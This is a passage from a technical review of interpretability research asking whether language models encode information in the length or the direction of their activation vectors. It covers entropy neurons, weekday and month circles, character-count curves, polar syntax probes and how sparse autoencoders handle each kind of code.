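Normalization explains the result for loss without a separate role for length. At a displacement of 1, a length edit changes a vector of length 20 to 21. A later addition of length 5 at right angles then turns it by 13.4 degrees instead of 14.0, an error of 0.6 degrees. A direction edit of the same displacement immediately turns the vector by 2.9 degrees, more than four times as much. Loss also rises faster than in proportion to the error, since doubling the displacement of the length edits from 1 to 2 increased their damage more than fourfold. A moderate difference in angle can therefore lead to a much larger difference in loss.

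Errors in direction also grow as later layers respond to them. Eight random steps of length 5 add up to a displacement of about 14 (5 × √8). At layer 15, the length edits had displaced the vectors by 12.7, close to this figure, but the direction edits had displaced them by 35.9. By the final layer, the displacements were 38.9 for the length edits and 123.8 for the direction edits.

At the first edited layer, a pure length edit leaves the LayerNorm output unchanged, so the LayerNorm repair has nothing to restore. In later layers, the outputs differ only because the vectors have changed direction, and restoring the outputs undoes part of this indirect damage. The repair therefore does not show that LayerNorm passes on information about length. The other 70% of the damage is also expected from this mechanism, because even with its inputs restored, each layer adds its output to a vector of the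 wrong length.

The two repairs also affect overlapping pathways. Attention's input passes through a LayerNorm, so restoring all LayerNorm outputs in a layer also restores its attention output. If both repairs covered the same layers, the LayerNorm repair did everything the attention repair did and also restored the feedforward inputs. It would then be surprising that the LayerNorm repair recovered less of the damage from direction edits (13.7%) than the attention repair did (28.4%).

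The correlation between parse depth and activation length is only 0.142, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in length. Vardhan and Teja report that length edits reduced this correlation by 75% and direction edits by only 11%, but this is hardly evidence that the model uses the correlation, because adding random amounts to a set of lengths weakens any correlation with them, while changing a vector's direction leaves its length the same. A better test would swap the lengths of two words at different depths and check whether the model makes the specific errors expected if it had confused their positions.

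The part-of-speech probes give little evidence that activation length encodes grammatical information. The comparison favours direction over length, because a length is one number and a direction in this model takes 1,024. But the length probe's accuracy also varied by layer. It was 33% to 40% in the first few layers but only about 19%, close to chance, between layers 8 and 20. The researchers made all their edits to length within that range of layers.

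The agreement result remains the most puzzling, but how the edits work suggests two explanations. One is that a random turn barely affects any particular feature. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, a random displacement of length 5 typically has a component of only about 0.16 along any given direction, such as one that separates singular from plural subjects. Predicting the next token depends on many features, so many small errors can do great damage to it, while agreement may depend mainly on one feature. A turn aimed at that feature might destroy agreement with a much smaller displacement. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that their results may not hold for targeted turns.

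The other explanation is that the length edits may have affected the two sentences in a pair differently. The edits stretched or shrank vectors at random, and stretching and shrinking have different effects. Stretching a vector from length 20 to 25 reduces the weight of later additions by 20%, while shrinking it to 15 increases that weight by a third. If the vectors were stretched for one sentence and shrunk for the other, the probabilities being compared would come from computations damaged in different ways. The paper does not specify whether both sentences received the same edit. Applying identical scaling factors to both would settle the question.

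Even if the agreement result holds up, it wouldn't show that the model encodes a variable in the length of its activations. Length can matter without representing any variable, because it affects how much a token's existing content counts relative to what later layers add.

### Different results in other models

Vardhan and Teja repeated parts of the study on four more models, and two results did not hold in all of them. The table compares three of these models with Pythia-410M.

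| Model | Normalization | Loss increase from direction edits relative to length edits (displacement 2) | Recovery from attention repair: direction edits | Recovery from attention repair: length edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | LayerNorm | 23.2 times | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 56.8 times | 23.8% | 2.0% |
| OPT-1.3B | LayerNorm | 32.7 times | 27.0% | 34.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | RMSNorm | 0.2 times | – | – |

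In OPT-1.3B, direction edits again raised the loss far more than length edits, but restoring attention helped more after length edits than after direction edits. This contradicts the proposed link between direction and attention. The fourth model, a version of OPT-1.3B trained to follow instructions, showed the same pattern. In TinyLlama, even the loss result was reversed, and length edits raised the loss about five times as much as direction edits.

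The researchers suspect that TinyLlama differs because it uses RMSNorm, but LayerNorm cancels a pure length edit just as completely.

Another possible cause is the size of the edits relative to the vectors. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) reports typical activation lengths of 6.3 at layer 8 of Mistral-7B, and of 58 at layer 9 and 407 at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. A displacement of 2 is therefore 32% of the typical length in Mistral-7B, but about 3% at layer 9 and 0.5% at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. For a vector of length 20 in Pythia-410M, it is 10%.

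For short vectors, length edits can do more damage than direction edits. Shortening a vector of length 2.5 by 2 leaves a length of 0.5, so later additions are five times as large relative to it and may outweigh its content. The matching direction edit turns the vector by 47 degrees and preserves more of that content. If the vector is shorter than 2, the length edit reverses its direction. Vardhan and Teja give typical lengths only for Pythia-410M, so it is unclear whether this happened in TinyLlama. The largest edits in Pythia have the same problem, since subtracting 20 from a vector of length 15 also reverses it.

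The size of the displacement relative to the vector's length may also explain why the ratio was higher in the larger Pythia model. Vardhan and Teja tentatively suggest that larger models rely more on direction. But the ratio falls as displacement grows, and the ratios for Pythia-1.4B at displacements of 5 and 10 (24.4 and 6.0) are close to those for Pythia-410M at 2 and 5 (23.2 and 5.4). The same pattern would appear if both models were equally sensitive but the larger model's vectors were 2 to 2.5 times as long. Setting the displacement as a fixed percentage of each vector's length would remove this ambiguity.

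### Swapping lengths and directions between tokens

Naihin and Stambler tested this differently while developing a sparse autoencoder that scores features mainly by cosine similarity. They took 500 random pairs of tokens from different texts at each of three layers of Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they replaced the direction of one token's vector with that of the other's while keeping its length, and separately replaced its length while keeping its direction. They measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

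Swapping directions changed the output 219 times as much as swapping lengths. Across the three layers, the ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560 and grew with depth. This growth fits the mechanism described above, because a vector's length affects the output only through later additions, and fewer additions remain near the end of the model. The ratio depends heavily on the set-up, though. Another measurement in the same paper gives a ratio of only about 10 at layer 18.

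The swaps also differed greatly in size. If two vectors of lengths 20 and 22 are at right angles, giving the first the second's length moves it by 2, while giving it the second's direction moves it by 28. When Naihin and Stambler instead compared switching to a random direction with multiplying the length by a factor between 0.5 and 5, the ratios were much smaller: 2.2 at layer 9, 3.5 at layer 18 and 11.6 at layer 27.

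The Pythia study and the swap test measure different things. The Pythia study tests whether a model is more sensitive to a movement along its activation vector or to one of the same distance across it, using edits that can create vectors that never occur in normal use. The swap test measures whether two real tokens affect the output differently mainly because of their directions or because of their lengths. Its edits use lengths and directions that do occur, though not always together. A model could be very sensitive to length and still show only a small effect from swapping lengths if most of its tokens have similar lengths.

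Qwen3-8B uses RMSNorm, as TinyLlama does, but direction mattered more than length for Qwen3-8B in every version of the test. This is further evidence that RMSNorm doesn't explain TinyLlama's reversal. The swap test can't rule out that a model encodes some specific variable as length, because averaging over random pairs and all possible next tokens could hide an effect on only a few sentences or predictions.

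### Neurons that regulate confidence

The clearest evidence that language models use activation length comes from the last step before the output. The model normalizes the final vector and multiplies it by a table of weights called the unembedding, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Shrinking all logits by the same factor makes the model less confident by evening out the probabilities, but doesn't change their order.

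A model can shrink its logits by adding a component that the unembedding ignores to the final vector. This makes the vector longer, so normalization divides every entry by a larger number. Suppose the final vector has two entries, the unembedding ignores the second, and the logit of "tea" exceeds that of "coffee" by twice the normalized first entry. RMSNorm turns (3, 1) into about (1.34, 0.45), which gives "tea" a probability of 94%. If the second entry increases to 4, the normalized vector is about (0.85, 1.13) and the probability falls to 85%.

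*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) showed that some neurons (single units of a feedforward step) work this way. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 with large output weights but little apparent effect on the logits, and named them entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding barely responds to about a dozen of the 768 dimensions of the final vector, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into these dimensions.

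To test the mechanism, the researchers set a neuron's activation to its average value and measured the change in loss, the neuron's total effect. They then repeated this with the normalization divisor held fixed, so that the neuron could affect the output only directly. The direct and total effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but the direct effect was much smaller for six entropy neurons, in some cases a small fraction of the total. Changes in the divisor explained about 80% of the effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

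One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. The researchers tested it on sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact repetition. During the repetition, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier copy and predict its next token, so the model becomes very confident. When the researchers held the neuron at its average activation from the first 100 tokens, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron's activation close to its level before the repetition, so it responds to their output. In 2025, *Context Copying Modulation* followed up on this link by studying whether entropy neurons also help regulate when a model copies from its context.

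Baroni and colleagues' models without LayerNorm provide an independent test. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium did not change which three entropy neurons were strongest. Replacing their activations with average values raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm, as expected if the neurons act through the divisor. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, with an average prediction entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues think this difference is too large to be due to the entropy neurons alone.

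Entropy neurons use a scale code, in which normalization converts the size of the vector's component in a few directions, relative to the rest of the vector, into confidence. A linear probe can read this component if it varies along a fixed direction. Direct logit attribution misses it because the method estimates a model component's effect by passing that component's output through the unembedding with the normalization divisor fixed. Baroni and colleagues found that these estimates differed from the true direct effects of GPT-2 Small's attention heads by 49% on average.

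The directions to which the unembedding responds weakly can also affect predictions without changing the divisor. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) studied the 5% of directions with the weakest response in each of ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. Xu replaced the final vector's component in those directions with its average and held the divisor fixed. These edits changed the logits less than random edits of the same length did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

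This is possible because the few most plausible tokens differ more along these directions than the whole vocabulary does. After "She poured the milk into the", a small change in the difference between the logits of "cup" and "glass" can determine the prediction, while much larger changes to the logits of thousands of implausible words barely affect it. Entropy neurons may therefore affect predictions directly as well as through length, which could help explain the 40% figure for Pythia and Gemma. Xu did not test the neurons themselves, and the 5% band is wider than the 1% to 2% of directions that Stolfo and colleagues used to identify them.

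Models can also regulate confidence by changing the direction of their activations. Stolfo and colleagues found a second group of neurons, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text. This moves the prediction towards or away from what one would guess without context. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) traces this effect to a single direction in the unembedding and argues that any part of the model can influence how much the prediction relies on token frequency by writing along that direction.

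Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions often changes its confidence, but entropy neurons don't appear to be the reason. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after this training and found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights and effects on the logits.

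## Clusters, directions, curves and lengths measured in language models

Edits to whole activation vectors show how sensitive a language model is to length and direction, but not how it encodes any particular variable. To study the encoding, researchers pick a variable, such as a number, a day of the week or the length of a line of text, and measure where the vectors for its different values lie. They have found clusters, circles, curves and meaningful distances. Many of these findings are only correlations, and later interventions often tested just part of the proposed encoding.

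### A jump between 9 and 10

Numbers have an order, but written numbers also fall into groups by their number of digits. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether there is an extra gap between these groups in language models' hidden states. Categorical perception is an effect in human psychology in which people tell two speech sounds apart more easily if the sounds belong to different categories, even when the physical difference is no larger.

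Cacioli put the numbers 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged each number's activation vectors over four sentences, and measured the cosine distance between every pair of numbers. One prediction for these distances was the difference between the two numbers' logarithms. The other added 1 to that difference if one number had one digit and the other had two. With natural logarithms, both predictions are 0.12 for 8 and 9, but for 9 and 10 the first is 0.11 and the second is 1.11.

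The second prediction ranked the distances more accurately at every layer in the main analysis of all six models. The same happened at 100. The table shows the average gain in rank correlation.

| Model | Tokens for 9 and for 10 | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 and 1 | 0.023 | 0.319 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 1 and 1 | 0.032 | 0.305 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 0.162 |
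| Mistral-7B | 2 and 3 | 0.060 | 0.268 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 and 2 | 0.063 | 0.279 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 and 3 | 0.087 | 0.476 |

At the best layer of each model, logarithms alone gave a correlation between 0.60 and 0.93, so the code also keeps the numbers in order and isn't purely categorical. The results fit an ordered arrangement with a jump.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may contribute to the jump. In four of the models, 10 takes one more token than 9. But Llama 3 uses a single token for each and still shows the jump, so token count can't be the whole explanation.

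The change in first digit from 9 to 10 and from 99 to 100 could also cause the jumps there. Cacioli's controls placed false boundaries at 15, where the second prediction did worse than the first, and at 150, where it gained at most 0.042. But the control numbers, 11 to 19 and 130 to 170, all begin with 1, so the first digit never changed. A control running from 25 to 35 would show whether a new first digit is enough to cause a jump.

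Learning a category doesn't seem to be enough to produce a jump. None of the models had one between cold and hot temperatures, although Cacioli notes that this boundary is vague. A model can also have the jump without being able to name the category. When asked whether a number had one digit or two, only Gemma and Qwen changed their answer near 10.

Cacioli intervened only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pushing its activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. At layer 5, this changed the gap between the logits of the two answers by 0.62, about 70 times the effect of a random direction. At layer 16, in the range where the jump is clearest, the change was only 0.018. The result shows that early layers use something along this direction, but that may be numerical size, which the model needs for the task, rather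 than the category, because two-digit numbers are also larger.

### Signs of single dimensions

In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla makes the more radical argument that every entry of an activation vector encodes content in its sign and confidence in its size. Every dimension would then combine a categorical code with a scale code.

Nalagatla first replaced each model's final vector with its signs, so that (0.4, −2.1, 1.3) would become (1, −1, 1), and had the model predict the next token from the result. Unedited vectors scored 99.5% to 100% on this test, so the score effectively measures agreement with the model's original top prediction.

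| Model | First choice unchanged | First choice still in top five | Change in a concept's logits after flipping its signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 56.5% | 84.0% | −10 to −14 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 49.0% | 72.0% | −19 to −24 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5% | 93.0% | −5 to −7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.5% | 59.5% | −5 to −9 |

A directional code would also survive this replacement, because a vector's signs preserve much of its direction. If the entries follow a bell curve around zero, the cosine similarity between a long vector and the vector of its signs is about √(2/π), or 0.80. That is an angle of 37 degrees, whereas two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost 90 degrees apart. The sizes of the entries also helped with more than confidence, since using the signs of only the 800 largest entries raised the top-five figures to between 77% and 96.5%.

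Nalagatla then looked for 175 categories, such as animals and professions. For each one, the method used 50 example tokens to find the dimensions with a typical sign, then scored a new token by the share of those signs it matched. This score is a linear probe with weights of +1 and −1, applied to signs instead of the original entries. The average AUC was between 0.975 and 0.993 for tokens in isolation, and between 0.72 and 0.86 for tokens in running text in the three models with reported figures. In one comparison, an ordinary linear probe did slightly better (AUC 0.9997 against 0.981). If single dimensions are the units of the code, the sign method should work less well after a random rotation of the activations.

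Nalagatla intervened during text generation by setting the entries for a concept to the opposite of their typical signs, without changing their sizes. The concept's tokens became much less likely (last column of the table), while flipping the same number of random entries had almost no effect. This confirms that the model uses these patterns. But flipping signs changes a vector's direction while preserving its length, so the same result would be expected from a directional code. Shrinking the entries by 90% without changing their signs would distinguish the two accounts, because it should remove most of a direction's strength but leave a switch's content intact.

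One control also seems inconsistent with the proposal. Setting the same entries to their typical signs should have strengthened the concept wherever the pattern was incomplete, but it had almost no effect.

### Weekdays and months on a circle

Weekdays have an order but no largest value, since Sunday leads back to Monday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for such variables in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B by grouping sparse autoencoder latents that point in similar directions. In both models, one group represented the weekdays in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. GPT-2 also represented the years of the twentieth century in a circle.

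The researchers tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday prompts and 143 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but can't use them for this task. It answered 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give.

In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe that maps each activation vector to its day's position on a circle. They then moved the vector to another day's position and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector. At layer 8 of Mistral, the answer for the substituted day was on average 2.58 logits above the original answer. The circle is therefore enough to encode the day, but the model may also store the day elsewhere, because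 the averaging would have removed any other copies.

The researchers also moved the point to 100 angles and to distances between 0 and 2 from the centre. Mistral's answer followed the angle, which confirms a directional code. They recorded only the top answer, so they would not have detected an effect of distance on confidence. In GPT-2, the radius of the circle varies with what Engels and colleagues call intensity, so the shape is closer to a cone. This matches Olah's two conditions for linear representation, with the value in the angle and the intensity in the size.

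*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) directly compares direction and length on the months task. Giving a token the average direction of another month while keeping its length changed the predictions in later layers. Giving it another month's average length had no effect beyond noise at any layer. This is evidence against a length code for months, but it is weak if the average lengths hardly differ between months, because the edit would then change very little.

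In ordinary text, the weekdays cluster at seven points with nothing in between, so the circle could still be a categorical code whose clusters happen to form a ring. Engels and colleagues therefore gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday" and found that the vectors moved from Monday's position towards Tuesday's. This suggests that the space between the clusters has meaning, but the evidence is a plot of layer 30, not an intervention.

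### The length of a line of text

Many documents have a fixed line width, so a model predicting their text must know when to start a new line. It receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Yet a linear probe after the first layers explained 98.5% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.985). That result alone could suggest, wrongly, that the model stores the count as a position on a straight line, as the counting networks of Grant and colleagues do.

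A linear probe can succeed on a curve if the curve keeps advancing in some direction. The points (cos *t*, sin *t*, *t*) form a helix, and a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) recovers *t* exactly while ignoring the first two coordinates, which trace a circle. We can therefore learn little about the shape of the code from the probe's success. Gurnee and colleagues began with one-dimensional probes and made little progress until they looked at features found without labels.

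Ten of those features respond to the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Usually two or three are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. We can therefore describe the code as ten discrete features or as a single curve. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gave almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. The two descriptions make nearly the same predictions, so choosing between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

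Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a straight line would be a poor way for the model to represent counts. The first is that keeping 150 counts equally far apart on a line would require very large activations, and normalization would push the large counts together. Suppose the vector for count *k* is (*k*, 10). Normalization preserves only its angle, which changes by 5.6 degrees between counts 1 and 2 but by only 0.03 degrees between 149 and 150. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without making the vectors much longer.

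The second reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width, which an attention head does by computing a dot product. If both quantities were single numbers, the dot product would multiply them, and the result would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. With curves, the head can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is then largest when the line is almost full. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

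Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. In another test, the next word did not fit on a line that already had 42 characters. Replacing the average vector for 42 with the one for another count, within the same six dimensions, changed whether the model started a new line. The researchers also predicted that the characters "@@", which mark a position in some code listings, could mislead the model. Inserting them into ordinary text drew the counting heads' attention and disrupted the line break.

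The model's estimate of the count depends on where the vector lies along the curve. The researchers describe the size of the vector's component in the six-dimensional subspace as the model's confidence in that estimate. Confidence would then be encoded by magnitude and the count by direction, but the interventions changed only the count.

### Long vectors and reasoning

In *The Tell-Tale Norm* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Zhang, Ding and colleagues propose that the length of the whole vector shows how intensely a model is reasoning. They had models answer questions with and without written reasoning, then picked the five sparse autoencoder latents in each layer whose activity increased most with reasoning. Across layers, the rank correlation between vector length and these latents' activity was 0.84 to 0.88 in three Qwen3 models and Llama 3 8B.

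Depth could explain much of this correlation. Both quantities rise in the last quarter of the layers, and any two quantities that rise with depth will correlate across layers. Comparisons within a layer are more informative because they hold depth fixed. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, vectors were longer during answers with written reasoning than during direct answers.

Length also correlated with the entropy of the model's predictions, at 0.52 to 0.67 in the last quarter of layers. Zhang and colleagues treat high entropy as a sign of reasoning because it often occurs where several continuations are plausible. But entropy neurons, which make predictions less certain by lengthening the final vector, could produce some of this correlation without reasoning.

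The paper also contains a theorem linking length to the reasoning latents. If the dictionary's directions are nearly at right angles and the autoencoder rebuilds the vector well, then

‖*h*‖² ≈ *z*₁² + *z*₂² + …

where *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the latents' activation strengths. Adding a reasoning component of length 5 at right angles to a vector of length 20 therefore increases its length to 20.6. A component for cooking or French grammar would have the same effect. The theorem connects length to reasoning only by assuming that reasoning is what distinguishes the two kinds of answer. It also concerns the length of the average vector, whereas the experiments averaged the lengths of individual vectors, and the two can differ greatly.

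In Qwen3-14B, researchers shrank unusually long vectors in the last quarter of the layers to a tenth of their length. Performance on reasoning benchmarks fell far more than when they shrank the same number of randomly chosen vectors. This shows that the tokens with long vectors matter, but not that the model uses their length. Later additions can outweigh a vector shrunk this much and change its direction, destroying whatever the direction encoded. If length expressed the intensity of reasoning, lengthening an ordinary token's vector should make the model treat that token as a reasoning step.

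Zhang and colleagues also used vector length to improve performance. Across their three methods, scores rose by an average of 4.5% relative to the baseline, and by 9.1% on difficult tasks. One method generates several answers and picks the one with the largest vector length summed over all tokens. This sum is biased towards long answers. An answer of 1,000 tokens with vectors of length 20 scores 20,000, while an 800-token answer with vectors of length 22 scores 17,600. Averaging over tokens would remove this bias. The researchers accept that length also varies with the subject of a task and probably reflects a mixture of factors.

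### Distances and angles between words

A model could also represent a relation between two words by how their vectors lie relative to each other. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe, which looks for the grammatical tree of a sentence. In "The cat chases the mouse", both nouns link directly to the verb, so "cat" and "mouse" are two steps apart. The probe learns a matrix *B* such that

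‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

approximates the number of steps between words *i* and *j*. This is a quadratic probe applied to the difference between two activation vectors. The distance it measures belongs to the pair, and adding the same vector to both words leaves it unchanged, so it is not a length code for either word.

Distance alone doesn't distinguish a subject from an object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón et al., 2024) therefore adds the direction of the difference between two words' vectors. Its polar probe is trained to make relations of the same type point the same way and relations of different types point at right angles to each other. On English sentences, this direction identified the type of relation with an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for the structural probe and 0.50 for a polar probe on a model with random weights.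 At layer 16, the polar probe recovered 70% of links, with the correct type and direction, in BERT-large, 63% in Llama 2 7B and 61% in Mistral 7B.

Untransformed activations already gave an AUC of 0.80. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that this is because words of the same class cluster together. If all articles have similar vectors and so do all nouns, then every difference between an article and its noun points in roughly the same direction, even if the model represents no relation between them. Word class can't fully explain the probe's results, because the probe also separates subjects from objects, and both are usually nouns linked to a verb. The researchers did not edit the activations, so the result for syntax is correlational.

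*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to relations described in text, such as "The ball is left of the plane". The five domains were the order of variables, spatial layouts, social interactions, family trees and metro maps. The sentences were in random order, so nearness in the text did not reveal which items were related. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation was about 0.80 between predicted and true distances, and 0.50 to 0.70 for relation type. Both were near zero in a model with random weights.

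The encoding became much harder to read as the number of objects or people grew. For social interactions and metro maps, adding two more cut the score for relation type by over half. Part of the difficulty is that a point representing a station in a flat space can't be the right distance from every other station, because the shortest route may double back through an interchange.

The researchers also found that adding a relation's direction to the correct answer's vector changed the model's probability of giving that answer. This confirms that the model uses the subspace, but not that distance and angle have separate roles, because moving one vector changes both its distance and its angle to the others. A stricter test would move two objects' vectors further apart without changing the direction between them, which should weaken the relation but not alter its type. Rotating the difference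 between the vectors without changing its length should alter the relation's type but not weaken it.

### Testing for all three codes in one model

These findings come from different models, and no one has convincingly shown all three codes in a single model. Llama 3 8B and its close relatives have the jump at 10, month circles that they use, and meaningful distances between objects, but the edits did not isolate the jump or the distances. GPT-2 Small has weekday circles and entropy neurons, which use a scale code, but it can't do the weekday task that would show whether it uses the circles.

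A good test would take three variables in one model and find an edit for each that predictably changes the variable's value. If a variable is stored as a direction, turning the vector should change the value, but stretching it should not. If it is stored as a magnitude, stretching the relevant component should change one specific value into another, as changing a token's scale did in the small recurrent networks. An edit that only damages the output in general, for example by raising the loss, would not be enough.

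A categorical code is harder to test. Moving an activation gradually from one cluster to another should leave the value unchanged until it switches abruptly. But a model that must name a weekday also switches abruptly from "Monday" to "Tuesday", even if the code is continuous. Researchers would need an output that can express intermediate values, such as the answer to a question about the time of day.

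Many common edits change several things at once, so they can't separate the codes. Steering, which usually means adding a multiple of a concept's direction to an activation vector, generally changes both the vector's angle and its length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) compared steering methods in seven language models. They found that concepts lie mainly in the angle, while length affects how stable the steering is and what else it changes. They suggest setting angle and length separately.

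The same approach could show whether a single variable uses more than one code. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one edit could move the character count along its curve without changing the size of the component, and another could halve the component without moving it along the curve. If the researchers' description is right, the first edit should change where the model breaks the line, and the second should only make the model less certain.

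## How sparse autoencoders handle each kind of code

Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral without labelling any weekdays. Sparse autoencoders can therefore reveal codes that nobody thought to probe for. But each latent is a fixed direction with a strength, which suits some codes better than others.

### The encoder and the decoder

The first part of an autoencoder, the encoder, computes how strongly each latent is active. For an activation vector *x*, it gives latent *i* the score

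*sᵢ* = *wᵢ*·(*x* − *c*) + *bᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the latent's list of encoder weights, *bᵢ* is a constant and *c* is a learned centre that all latents share. The strength *zᵢ* equals the score if the score is positive, and is zero otherwise. TopK is the version that keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each vector, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch of vectors, with an average of *k* per vector. The second part, the decoder, then rebuilds the vector as

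*x̂* = *c* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

where *dᵢ* is the latent's direction, usually a vector of length 1.

Each latent is thus a linear probe with a cut-off at zero. It responds only on one side of a flat boundary, and the response grows with distance from that boundary. The earlier examples show what this implies for each code. The results for clusters, directions, scales and values near zero come from the equations with *c* set to zero, not from measurements of trained autoencoders.

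### Clusters and directions

In the categorical code for lamps, red was at (4, 1), green at (1, 4) and blue at (4, 4). Each cluster can have its own latent because *x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1 is positive only for red, *x*₂ − *x*₁ − 1 only for green, and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 6 only for blue.

The equations don't guarantee this outcome. The blue vector is also 0.8 times the red one plus 0.8 times the green one, so an autoencoder that allows two active latents can rebuild it without a third. It would then represent a blue lamp as a mixture of red and green. A penalty on total strength discourages this, because the mixture needs a total strength of 6.6, while a separate blue latent needs only 5.7.

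A cluster in the middle of others is harder to isolate. Suppose white lamps are at (3, 3), the average of the red, green and blue clusters. Any latent's score for white is then the average of its scores for those three colors, so a latent that responds to white must also respond to at least one of them, unless stronger latents suppress it there.

Latents can point towards red, green and blue on the colour circle. A dim red lamp activates the red latent with strength 1 and a bright one with strength 3, so the active latent gives the colour and its strength gives the brightness. Yellow, at (0.5, 0.87), is the sum of red and green. If the encoder weights equal the three directions, yellow activates the red and green latents with strength 0.5 each. The decoder then returns (0.25, 0.43), which has the right direction but half the length. A fourth latent for yellow would fix this, and further latents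 would improve the colours in between. A large enough dictionary will therefore tend to split a curve into short segments, with a separate latent for each.

### Two scales on one direction

The small recurrent networks studied by Csordás and colleagues stored a token's position in the scale of its vector. In the example with three tokens, the final state was 0.57*u*₁ + 0.27*u*₂ + 0.10*u*₃. If an autoencoder has one latent for each token, the latent for "e" has a strength of 0.57 when "e" comes first and 0.27 when it comes second. A researcher who interprets latents by looking at which inputs activate them will find the token but miss its position.

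A second latent with the same direction and a constant of −0.4 would activate only on the larger value. But one latent already reconstructs both values, so adding another would do little to reduce the training loss.

The last tokens are also the easiest to lose. If the token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, leaving out the third token removes only about 2.5% of the state's squared length. A TopK autoencoder with *k* = 2 would drop this token.

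### Values near zero

In the BlueDot classifier, texts that mention a country lie close to zero on the food axis, and other texts lie further out on either side. An autoencoder can cover this axis with two latents that point in opposite directions.

| Text mentions | Component on the food axis | Strength of the first latent | Strength of the opposite latent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | +3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
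| Food and a country | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A country only | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

No latent on this axis can respond to the country texts alone, because its score would have to be positive in the middle and negative at both ends. The first latent alone predicts country with an AUC of only 0.625, but the sum of the two latents' strengths separates the classes perfectly. A linear probe trained on the latents can therefore detect a feature that a linear probe trained on the activation vectors cannot.

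This only works if small values still activate the latents. With a constant of −1 or lower, both latents are inactive for every country text. They are also inactive for any vector unrelated to food, so inactivity alone would not identify a country. A value stored at exactly zero has the same problem whatever the constants are.

### How trained dictionaries divide curves

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined curves and other shapes in the activations of layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. It calls a shape a "manifold" if each position on it stands for a value of some concept. Temperatures and ages lay along lines, weekdays on a circle and years on a helix. When the researchers moved an activation vector along one of these shapes, the model's next-word probabilities shifted smoothly, for instance from "cold" towards "hot".

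An autoencoder could represent such a shape compactly by keeping the same small group of latents active everywhere on it and changing only their strengths. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. For example, two latents along the axes can capture a circle of radius 1 centred at (2, 2), because both coordinates stay positive, between 1 and 3. The other arrangement is tiling, in which latents specialise in different regions of the shape. Tiling is called shattering if the regions barely overlap, and dilution if many redundant latents overlap.

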